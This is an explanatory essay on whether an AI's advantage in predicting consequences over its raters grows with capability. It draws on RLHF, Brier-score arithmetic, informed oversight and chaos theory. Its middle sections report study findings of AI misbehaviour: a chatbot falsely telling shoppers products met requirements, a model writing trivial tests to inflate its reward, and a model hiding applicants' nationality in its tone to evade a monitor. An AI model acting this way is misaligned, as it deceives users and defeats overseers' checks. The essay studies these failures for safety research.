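# Whether an AI's advantage in predicting consequences grows with its capability

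## Rating actions whose effects come later

Foresight advantage is how much more accurately an AI system predicts the consequences of an action than the person or program rating the action does. It matters for AI safety because developers train many systems on ratings of their proposals. If a system can foresee that an attractive proposal will turn out badly and its rater cannot, the rater will reward the proposal anyway, and training will make such proposals more common. Nobody has settled whether this advantage grows with capability, meaning general skill as measured by broad benchmarks.

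In training from ratings, an AI system, or agent, repeatedly proposes actions, and a rater scores each proposal. The score becomes the agent's reward, and the training algorithm makes proposals like the high-scoring ones more likely. People are too slow and expensive to score every proposal, so developers usually add a "reward model", a program that predicts what the raters would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model against the reward model's scores. Because the reward model is fitted to the raters' preferences, their mistakes carry over into it.

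The rater can also be an AI. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings are consistent but biased. For delayed effects, bias is probably worse, because noise averages out over thousands of ratings but a mistaken belief about the future that every rater shares does not.

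### The bus fares

Suppose a city asks an AI adviser how to get more people to ride its buses. The adviser proposes replacing distance-based fares with a low flat fare. A transport official has to rate the proposal now, but its effect on ridership won't be clear for a year.

The official can check today whether the proposal is lawful, clear and within budget, but can only forecast whether it will fill the buses. The score therefore contains a forecast, even if the official doesn't write one down. Foresight advantage concerns only this forecast. The score also contains a value judgement about how much extra passengers are worth to the city, so two people who agree on the forecast can still disagree about the score.

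Queensland ran something close to this experiment when it cut public transport fares to 50 cents in August 2024. The Queensland Government's *Public Transport records tumble with 50 cent Fares* (2024) reported that trips in the state's south-east rose 11.1% in the first week compared with the week before. After six months, the Queensland Government (2025) reported patronage 18.3% above the same period in 2023. A year after the fares became permanent, patronage was 21% above the period before the cut, according to the Queensland Government's *LNP's Permanent 50 Cent Fares delivers savings and drives up patronage*. An official who had rated the policy on its first week would have seen a little over half of the later rise, though the comparisons use different baselines.

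Even the 21% does not isolate the effect of the fares, because Brisbane also revamped its bus network in June 2025, with extra services and new routes (Bowen, 2025). A rater has to forecast the difference between ridership with the scheme and ridership without it, and nobody ever observes both.

One could avoid the forecast by waiting a year and rewarding the adviser on the result, but training needs many results. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on real outcomes in *Future-as-Label*, and its Brier score (an error measure defined below) on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179. But they used 5,120 events that had already resolved, at horizons of days to several weeks, where the horizon is the time between an action or forecast and the outcome it concerns. The model also had no part in causing those events. A new fare scheme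 has no archive of past outcomes, because no one has tried it in that city.

A simulator can supply the missing outcomes if someone can build a good one. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a 90-day simulated wholesale business in which customers who receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks. The simulator grades each agent on the change in the value of the business after the last day, so no rater has to guess. No simulator that trustworthy exists for a whole city's travel habits. Without one, developers tend to use immediate signals instead. *Position* (2026), for example, argues that training substitutes measures such as engagement for effects on users' well-being, which are delayed and hard to observe.

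*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ratings of a chatbot changed after buyers learned the outcome of their purchases. Participants shopped from a list of products whose features were hidden, asked a chatbot about them, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but was nearly unchanged, at 3.69 and then 3.71, for one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The chatbot's advantage over the shoppers came from having a table of the hidden features. The experiment used a small model, with eight billion parameters, and did not vary its capability, so it offers no evidence on whether a stronger model would have produced a larger gap between the two ratings.

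In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method that deliberately relies on the overseer's forecasts. The reward for each step is the immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, and that estimate must not draw on the observed results of the agent's action. This is meant to stop an agent from learning a long sequence of steps that earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. However, the agent also will not learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its reward came from the result of the game. A human rater scoring the move on the spot would presumably have marked it down.

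### Measuring the error of a forecast

"Ridership will probably rise" is too vague to score. Take instead the event that, twelve months after the flat fare starts, weekday bus trips stand at least 10% above their level in the same month before the change. Each forecaster states a probability for it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some leaderboards turn the scale round, as with the index that Epoch AI charts for forecasting by AI systems.)

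Let the true probability of the event be p and the forecast be q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

and adding and subtracting p² gives

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error. It does not contain q, so no forecast can lower it. The term (p − q)² is the error the forecaster adds, which *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) calls "divergence". It is zero only when q equals p, so a forecaster who wants a good Brier score does best to state an honest belief.

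Suppose the true probability is 0.3. The official, who likes the scheme, estimates it at 0.6, and the adviser estimates it at 0.4. The irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both. The official's misestimate adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.30, and the adviser's adds 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.22. The foresight advantage is the difference, 0.08.

The irreducible error cancels in that subtraction, so the adviser's advantage cannot exceed the official's own avoidable error, however capable the adviser becomes. An adviser with perfect judgement would say 0.3 and have an expected error of 0.21, for an advantage of 0.09. The adviser who says 0.4 already has eight ninths of that. On a fixed question with a fixed rater, then, even a large gain in capability may add very little to the advantage.

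A single fare scheme would not reveal the gap either. Three times in ten, ridership does clear the 10% mark. The official then scores 0.16 and the adviser 0.36, so the official looks like the better forecaster despite being the worse one. With these numbers, the average difference of 0.08 reaches twice its standard error only after around twenty comparable, independent schemes.

The definition covers only forecasts, and an agent that forecasts well may still act badly. In the simulated wholesale business, Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which a model had written down its estimate of demand. In 107 of them, the model stocked less than 60% of that estimate.

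### Whose probability?

The phrase "true probability" assumes a particular set of available facts. In a single city, the event will either happen or not. A probability of 0.3 means that it happens in three in ten of all the cases that look the same on those facts. Someone with more facts can tell some of those cases apart.

Suppose the scheme's success depends largely on whether the buses already run full at rush hour. The chance of a 10% rise is 0.5 with spare seats and 0.1 with full buses. If half of such cities have spare seats, a forecaster who does not know which kind this is can do no better than answer 0.3, with an expected error of 0.21. A forecaster who has read the occupancy records can answer 0.5 or 0.1 accordingly. The expected error is then 0.25 in cities with spare seats and 0.09 in cities with full buses, or 0.17 on average. So 0.04 of the error that looked irreducible came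 from not having read the records. The maximum advantage over an official also increases. If the official says 0.6 in both kinds of city, with an expected error of 0.30, the best-informed adviser now has an advantage of 0.13, up from the previous limit of 0.09.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove the general version, in which "irreducible" is always relative to some level of information. They also show that a well-calibrated forecaster can still be outperformed by a better-informed one. In their example, an event has a probability of 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.1 in the rest. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half the time, but has a Brier score 0.16 worse than that of someone who can tell the cases apart. An official could likewise be perfectly calibrated and still predict much less accurately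 than the adviser.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that more information cannot worsen an ideal forecaster's expected score, and that it leaves the score unchanged only if it leaves the forecast unchanged. But real forecasters can misread what they are given, and an adviser with every record in the city archive may still draw the wrong conclusion.

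An advantage can therefore come from having more facts or from using the same facts better. The official can close a gap in information by asking for the occupancy records, but a gap in judgement will remain after both have read them.

### What it would mean for the advantage to grow

People who say that an AI's foresight advantage grows with capability may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. They may mean that the agent's own forecasts improve, that the gap widens between the agent and a rater who works alone, or that the gap widens even against an assisted rater, who uses AI tools to research, forecast or criticise before scoring. The table below compares the three for the flat fare, using a true probability of 0.3 and made-up forecasts.

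| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's forecast | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Unaided rater's forecast | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Assisted rater's forecast | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Agent's expected error | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Unaided rater's expected error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Assisted rater's expected error | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Advantage over the unaided rater | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Advantage over the assisted rater | 0.03 | 0.01 |

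In the same two columns, the agent improves, its lead over the unaided official grows, and its lead over the assisted official shrinks. Had the assisted official stayed at 0.50, the agent's lead over that official would have grown to 0.04. Whether this lead grows or shrinks depends on how much of each improvement in AI reaches the rater, which a rising score on a forecasting benchmark does not measure.

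If the proposals stay the same, an agent's lead over an unaided rater grows as the agent improves, because the rater does not improve. But a stronger adviser may drop the flat fare and propose prices that change by the hour with crowding on each route. The official's forecast for that scheme could be far worse than the forecast of 0.6 for the flat fare, and a larger error by the official raises the ceiling on the agent's lead. An agent's average lead can therefore grow because the agent forecasts better or because it proposes actions that the rater understands less well. A study has to hold the action fixed to separate these two causes.

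The adviser's advantage also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For next week's ridership, the official can wait for the ticket counts. For ridership in thirty years, both forecasters may know little beyond how often such schemes have worked elsewhere, and if they give the same answer, the advantage is zero. The advantage may well be largest in between. For example, transport planners often forecast with elasticities, which measure how much ridership changes for a given change in price. Litman (2004), in *Transit Price Elasticities and Cross-Elasticities*, warned that the commonly used values are too low for long-run effects. An official who relies on them will underestimate the effect of a fare cut more at five years than at one. An adviser that corrects for this bias could be more accurate than the official at five years and equally accurate at one.

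## The argument that stronger agents foresee what their raters cannot

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, bases the argument on the fact that some effects come far too late to serve as rewards. An AI whose only goal is human happiness might do well to support basic science, since the research could one day improve cancer treatment. In principle, a developer could reward the AI once patients are happier, but no training process can run enough 40-year trials for an agent to learn from them. Christiano concludes that the score has to be based on the rater's own forecast, as it was with the bus fares.

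Someone can carry out the action first and let the rater see the early results before judging it, as the transport official might look at a month of ticket counts. The rater can also compare two proposals instead of scoring each alone. Christiano gives the example of estimating how a cup of coffee will affect Alice's happiness a year from now. If a rater estimates her happiness with the coffee, then without it, and subtracts, the result will be almost pure noise. A direct comparison may do better, so developers could have two agents propose rival actions and reward whichever agent the rater prefers. This discourages an agent from proposing something visibly worse than another option it could think of, but it doesn't address flaws the rater can't see.

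Rewarding an agent according to the consequences its rater expects also limits what the agent can learn. The agent gains nothing from foreseeing more than the rater does if the extra foresight never raises its score. With a human rater, this training alone would produce roughly human-level reasoning about long-term effects.

Despite that limit, an agent can pick up foresight elsewhere, for example from general training on text or from tasks with quick outcomes. It can then use that foresight to work out which proposals will score well, including ones it expects to turn out badly.

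### What the rater would need to know

Christiano calls what is missing "informed oversight", meaning that the rater should know whatever the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. This doesn't require the rater to understand everything that happens inside the agent.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online wiki, gives a more formal condition. Let U(y) be the real value of an action y and B(y) the rater's score for it. The agent looks for the action with the highest expected score. Suppose that, given everything the agent knows, the expected score of every action equals its expected value:

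E[B(y)] = E[U(y)]

If an agent can't predict which way its rater's mistakes will go, the action with the highest expected score is also the one with the highest expected value, even if the rater makes many mistakes.

Suppose the official gives the flat bus fare 7 out of 10 and a peak-hour surcharge 5. The adviser has worked out that the flat fare will overload the buses and deserves only a 4, and that the surcharge deserves its 5. The adviser can therefore predict the three-point error in the flat fare's score, and training will reward the worse proposal.

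A rater can fail this test even when it is smarter than the agent. In one of Arbital's examples, the agent solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and gives the rater only part of its grid. The agent knows this partial grid can be completed because it has already completed it. The rater can solve the puzzle too, but will usually reach a different solution, so it can't tell whether the agent's grid can be completed. A computer could easily check an ordinary Sudoku, so the example only works for a much larger one.

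The agent can easily close this gap by showing the full grid. The gap in Arbital's other example is harder to close. The rater wants cat pictures that contain no hidden messages. Anyone who finds a message can prove it is there by decoding it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. A rater who can't tell the two kinds apart has to give them the same score.

Agents can also know things they never worked out explicitly. Training adjusts a model over an enormous number of examples and keeps whatever patterns improve its results. A rater could look through the same examples and never notice those patterns. A user can probably find everything a linear regression contains by reading its coefficients, but nobody can say the same of a large neural network. So informed oversight probably gets harder as models grow, unless the tools for reading them improve.

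### Refuse or approve

A rater who lacks the agent's knowledge faces a dilemma. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an incomprehensible argument about physics. The rater can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

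A rater who insists on an explanation gives up many good actions that work for reasons nobody has found. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and an agent may likewise find that an action works long before anyone can say why. Giving the rater AI help may not solve this for long, because by the time the rater can follow the first accelerator design, the agent may have moved on to designs that are even harder to follow. This is the part of the argument closest to a claim that the gap grows.

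Raters could instead approve actions because similar ones have worked before. But if a company rewards its security AI whenever the logs show no attack, an AI that stops every attack will have a perfect record, and so will one that disables the logging. If the AI knows which it is doing and the rater does not, the rater can't find out from the record.

Every action has some effects that the rater understands and others that it doesn't, so the rater can't simply approve the actions it understands and reject the rest. It still has to decide how much ignorance to accept.

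Christiano expects competition to push people to approve good ideas they don't understand, since a developer who refuses them will fall behind one who accepts them. In the interview, he called competitive pressure in some sense the only reason there is a problem. He then softened this, guessing that the problem might still be a third as large without competition, because most people want to be richer next year anyway.

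An obvious objection is that raters also miss things when they act alone. The official who designs a fare scheme without AI will overlook some of its consequences. If the official approves only proposals that would have seemed good as the official's own ideas, it isn't clear why the adviser makes matters worse.

Defenders of the argument reply that the official's own oversights are accidents. People who design a scheme themselves usually know why it should work, and they aren't trying to get it past anyone. But training on the official's scores favours whatever scores highest, and a proposal can score highly because its flaws are the kind the official misses. The more proposals are tried in training, the more will score highly for this reason.

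This reply seems right about the direction of the effect, but it overstates the contrast, because people also repeat things that appeared to work. A network administrator who tries twenty fixes and keeps the one that silenced the alarm may have only broken the alarm. Anyone who uses an imperfect test to choose among options will tend to select for flaws that the test misses, and an agent in training searches through far more options than an administrator does.

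### Yudkowsky's stronger claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people cannot determine whether a sufficiently advanced AI's output will have good consequences by inspecting it. *AGI Ruin* (2022; edited version published by MIRI in 2025) lists this among dozens of reasons to expect such AI to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky argues that the consequences depend on how the output affects the real world, which people only partly understand, and that a powerful AI also considers options people would never think of.

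Yudkowsky adds that the most valuable plans are the ones people could not have made themselves. Such plans depend on facts that the AI has discovered and people have not, so people can't work out all the results from what they know. If they could, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics they don't know.

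This reasoning has a gap, because someone who can't foresee all the effects of a plan may still be able to tell whether it is good on balance. Patients judge surgeons and passengers judge airlines without following every step, because they can rely on track records and experts. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that a new and very powerful plan has no track record and that an AI might deceive the experts. That answer may be correct for a single irreversible plan, but it is much weaker for fare schemes, which a city can try on two routes first.

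Yudkowsky also notes in his list that human raters make systematic and therefore predictable errors, which are the kind that Arbital's condition rules out. This point bears on more ordinary systems.

### A sacrifice in chess

In chess, an engine can judge a move better than the person rating it, even though both see the whole board. The engine might give up its queen to start an attack that wins twelve moves later. A club player who looks four moves ahead sees only a lost queen and rates the move as a blunder. If the engine learned from that player's ratings, it would learn to avoid winning sacrifices like this one.

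The player cannot see far ahead, so they rate a move highly if it wins a pawn immediately, even if it loses the game twelve moves later. An engine trained on that rating learns to play losing moves, whereas in the queen example it only missed a good idea. Chess programs can avoid both problems by learning from the results of games, as AlphaGo did.

Suppose the sacrifice wins 90% of the time against a certain opponent and the player estimates 10%. The player's avoidable error, measured by the Brier score, is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. An engine that searches only four moves ahead finds just the lost queen and also estimates 10%, so its foresight advantage is zero. Searching eight moves ahead gives the same result. An engine that searches far enough to find the attack might estimate 80%, for an advantage of 0.63. A perfect estimate would add only another 0.01.

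On this one move, then, the advantage stays at zero, jumps, and then stops growing. Averaged over thousands of positions that require different depths of search, the advantage would rise steadily until deeper search no longer changed the answers. In noughts and crosses, it would stop rising almost immediately because any adult can see to the end of the game. Yudkowsky concedes that a superintelligence might have no advantage in a domain that simple.

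Farquhar and colleagues point out in discussing AlphaGo's move 37 that a baffling strategy may be good in a way that people haven't discovered, or it may exploit a mistake in the reward. The rules of Go define winning exactly, which rules out the second explanation for move 37. In most other work, both explanations are possible, and the rater often can't tell which is correct.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

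The shopping study by Liang and colleagues shows the harm on a small scale. The human part had 200 participants across ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per scenario assigned to each chatbot. Besides the ratings, the researchers measured how much good each purchase did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

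| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The average shopper would have been better off walking away than listening to the first chatbot. The researchers found no significant correlation between that chatbot's immediate ratings and the benefit to the shopper.

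In simulated training runs, ratings and benefit moved in opposite directions. A seven-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average benefit of −0.71. It had learned to say that televisions met the customer's requirements when they did not. The same model had a lower rating (0.41) but a higher benefit (0.18) when trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

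In training, a model with 70 billion parameters, rather than a person, played the customer and rated the chatbot. It was about ten times the chatbot's size and still gave it the wrong rewards. This is good evidence that a gap in foresight corrupts training. But the gap came from the chatbot's table of hidden features, not from capability, since the weaker system had the advantage.

The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own model, the benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Their explanation is that the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying.

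Hindsight is much less useful for the effects that Christiano worries about. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can misjudge the difference between two policies after seeing N steps of the outcome. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the unseen steps can contribute at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. With annual steps and a discount of 1% a year, γ is 0.99, so up to 66% of the largest possible difference could still be unseen after forty years. A simulator can run past that point, but then someone has to trust its forecast.

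### Rewarding only what the rater expects to work

Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, propose MONA, which drops the expected future rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises and leaves the rater's foresight as the only source of long-term reward. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the rater.

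In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The rater checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better, even though both versions of the model received the same feedback at each step. However, the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task for training to improve it.

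Another experiment used simulated loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, and the monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and its decisions barely changed when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

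The two papers disagree about whether to show raters the outcome. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the outcome. They passed the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and rewarded the agent according to that copy's loan decision. The agent went back to encoding the applicant's nationality in the tone of the application, which supports MONA's rule that approval must not depend on observed outcomes.

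But the two results are compatible. Liang and colleagues addressed single misleading answers, which MONA does not prevent, while Farquhar and colleagues addressed tricks that take several steps. Hindsight helped with the first problem but made the second possible again. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep foresight-based ratings and find another way to help raters catch single bad actions.

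Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered detectable and limited, because it loses good plans that the rater fails to appreciate. If agents' foresight did exceed their raters', MONA would lose more of the best plans.

They also tested what happens when the rater's foresight gets worse. In a small grid world, an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, but could cheat by blocking a camera with one box and scoring twice. They added random noise to the approval score. As the noise grew, the agent needed to plan further ahead on its own to do the task well, and planning further ahead made cheating more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon still gave good performance without cheating. That is encouraging, but the experiment did not test a bias that every rater shares, which is probably the worse problem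 for delayed effects.

### From a gap to a growing gap

The argument shows that a foresight gap can exist and can do harm. But the size of the gap is a poor guide to the size of the harm, because training responds to how the rater ranks proposals. Suppose the flat fare has a 0.3 chance of raising ridership by 10%, fares that vary with crowding have a 0.2 chance, and the adviser knows both numbers. An official who estimates 0.6 and 0.5 is badly wrong about each scheme, which gives the adviser an average advantage of 0.09, but still ranks them correctly. An official who estimates 0.45 and 0.5 gives the adviser a smaller advantage, about 0.06, but ranks the schemes wrongly and so rewards the worse one.

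To conclude that the gap grows, one must also assume that agents' error falls by more than raters' error in absolute terms. In the original bus example, the official's avoidable error was 0.09 and the adviser's was 0.01, so the gap was 0.08. If both errors halve, the gap halves too, even though the adviser's error is still a ninth of the official's. If the official's error falls by more than 0.01, the gap narrows even if the adviser becomes perfect. A good forecaster has little error left to remove, so on a fixed set of proposals even a slowly improving rater will catch up.

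The premise is plausible for a person rating alone, but Christiano himself plans to avoid that situation by giving the rater copies of the current AI as assistants. If raters improve, the case for a growing gap depends on the proposals becoming harder to follow, as the accelerator designs do. The gap can then grow even while the rater gets better at judging every proposal the weaker agent would have made.

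## The argument that unpredictability limits everyone's foresight

An agent can foresee only what the facts available to it determine. In the bus example, even an adviser with perfect judgement had an expected error of 0.21, because the known facts left the outcome open. If most consequences that matter are similarly open, a more capable agent soon foresees nearly everything that can be foreseen, and its lead over the rater stops growing. People who argue this way usually start from chaos theory, because in some chaotic systems one can calculate how far ahead anyone can predict.

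In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Two ordinary pendulums released at almost the same angle swing almost in step, but two double pendulums, each with a second pendulum hanging from the end of the first, can soon be moving in completely different ways. Chance plays no part in this, so someone who knew a double pendulum's exact position and speed could in principle calculate its whole future. But every measurement has some error, which makes the prediction less accurate the further ahead it goes.

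Call the initial error ε and its growth rate λ. After a time t, the error is about εe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting εe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction time:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

Errors grow at vastly different rates in different systems. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, gives figures for 1/λ, the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. This time is typically less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons, and probably at least 100,000 years for the churning of the Earth's mantle. Chaos in the mantle therefore doesn't limit any forecast that people care about.

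A forecaster can't change λ, the rate at which errors grow, however clever it is. It can only reduce ε, the initial error, and the length of a useful forecast grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) recounts a 1972 talk in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days. At that rate, halving the initial error would add three days to a forecast, and making it a thousand times smaller would add about thirty.

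The agent's lead over the rater, measured in time, is the difference between their two prediction times:

(1/λ) ln(ε_rater/ε_agent)

The tolerated error Δ cancels out, so the lead depends only on the ratio of the two initial errors. If both forecasters measure ten times more precisely, both can predict further ahead, but the agent's lead stays the same.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, calculated the limit for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with a gap L of 5 cm between any two. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces off the disks perfectly. The player launches the ball once and wants it to keep bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

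Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a part of the surface whose angle is off by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, its path is off by at least

2Ld/R = (2 × 5/2)d = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. In twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk in the middle or miss it. A more careful launch would not help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain.

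Heninger stresses that the rules of the game are simple and that more thinking doesn't solve the problem. A superintelligence might do better than people after eight bounces if it could design sharper cameras or machine a more precise ball, but it would soon reach the same limit.

With time counted in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6. The formula then gives the following limits for three levels of precision.

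| Error at launch | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold increase in precision from one row to the next adds only about 4.3 predictable bounces, since ln 1000 / ln 5 is about 4.3.

Suppose the rater can measure to 0.1 millimetres and the agent to 0.1 micrometres, and both must forecast an event in the ball's path that happens half the time. At the second bounce, both know the answer, so the agent has no advantage. At the sixth, the agent still knows but the rater's best forecast is 50%, so the agent's advantage is 0.25. At the fifteenth, both forecast 50% and the advantage is zero again.

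If the agent's precision improves to the width of an atom, its lead lasts until about the eleventh bounce instead of the seventh, and it can never grow beyond that. If the rater meanwhile gets the agent's old camera, the lead covers about as many bounces as before but starts later.

In this example, the agent's advantage over the rater comes entirely from its better camera. A more capable agent with the rater's camera would predict no better than the rater, because any competent program can compute the geometry. In most real forecasting, the forecaster also has to work out the rules, so a more capable agent can reduce its error without better measurements. The pinball limit applies only to the error that remains once the forecaster understands the system.

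Logarithmic growth is not always slow, either. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly. They guess that this is because forecasters have used exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder. If AI developers can keep increasing an agent's precision exponentially, its prediction horizon will lengthen at a steady rate until it reaches a physical limit. How much this growth matters depends on how far away the limit is.

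### Lorenz's finite limit

The pinball player can always predict another bounce by measuring more precisely, at least until the errors are as small as atoms. But in 1969 Lorenz proposed that in a fluid with movements of many sizes, such as the atmosphere, reducing the initial error cannot extend the forecast past a certain finite time.

Palmer explains this using the grids in weather models. A model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models in 2024, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that observations are perfect and that such a model can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. Its only error is whatever happens inside the boxes. Now halve the width of the boxes. The remaining error is confined to smaller eddies, but errors in smaller eddies grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days.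 Halving the boxes again adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

An agent with a perfect model and a vastly larger computer than the rater's could at most double the rater's seven-day forecast, because no number of halvings extends a forecast past two weeks.

The factor of ½ is only Palmer's illustration. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) gives the general condition. Each halving of eddy size multiplies the time an error takes to spread by 2^(−β), and the total time is finite if β is greater than zero. Lorenz found a β of about ⅔ for the way energy is usually divided between large and small eddies in the atmosphere, so each step takes about 0.63 times as long as the one before. With that number, the limit in Palmer's example would be about 19 days instead of 14. Lorenz's own estimate for the atmosphere was slightly over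 two weeks.

This limit is stricter than the one ordinary chaos imposes. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that Lorenz meant this limit by "the butterfly effect", though most people use the phrase for any system that is sensitive to small changes. If atoms and quantum mechanics did not limit precision, ever-better measurements would eventually make any bounce in the pinball game predictable, but they would not remove the limit in Lorenz's model.

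Mathematicians have proved that solutions to the standard equations for a two-dimensional fluid can be forecast as far ahead as one likes if the initial error is small enough, which appears to contradict Lorenz's limit. Leung and colleagues explain that viscosity smooths out eddies below a certain scale, so a forecaster who could measure and model everything down to that scale would escape the limit. They consider this practically impossible for the atmosphere. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit follows rigorously from the equations for real three-dimensional fluids.

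The logarithmic formula works in turbulent air only while the error stays smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies. For a wind of 10 metres per second and large eddies a kilometre across, a formula in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) implies that keeping the error below that speed for just 100 seconds would require an initial error about 10^13,700 times smaller still. The random motion of molecules would immediately ruin any such attempt.

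None of this shows that present forecasters are close to the limit. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory guaranteeing that predictability decays does not give the rate. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied forecasts of two winter storms and suggested that the main problem may often be errors in the large-scale pattern, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest eddies. Better measurements and models can reduce large-scale errors, so a more capable forecaster could still gain an advantage before reaching Lorenz's barrier.

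How far ahead the weather can be predicted also varies from day to day. Meteorologists typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. The more these forecasts diverge, the less predictable the weather is. A forecaster who can tell when the weather is predictable has an advantage over one who is equally confident every day.

An AI can be wrong about how far ahead prediction is possible. Palmer describes a test by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who made the initial differences between pairs of forecasts a thousand times smaller. The differences grew very quickly in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in the AI weather model Pangu. Someone relying on Pangu might conclude that much better measurements would allow much longer forecasts. Palmer thinks Pangu missed this fast growth because real measurements are never precise enough for it to appear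 in the training data.

### From weather to companies and elections

Most of the actions that raters will judge affect people, and nobody has derived a value of λ for a city or an economy. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman nevertheless expect the same pattern. Their first claim is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon gets longer. They say that companies and countries are sensitive to small changes, as chaotic systems are, and contain many people who are themselves hard to predict. They don't claim that companies and countries are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

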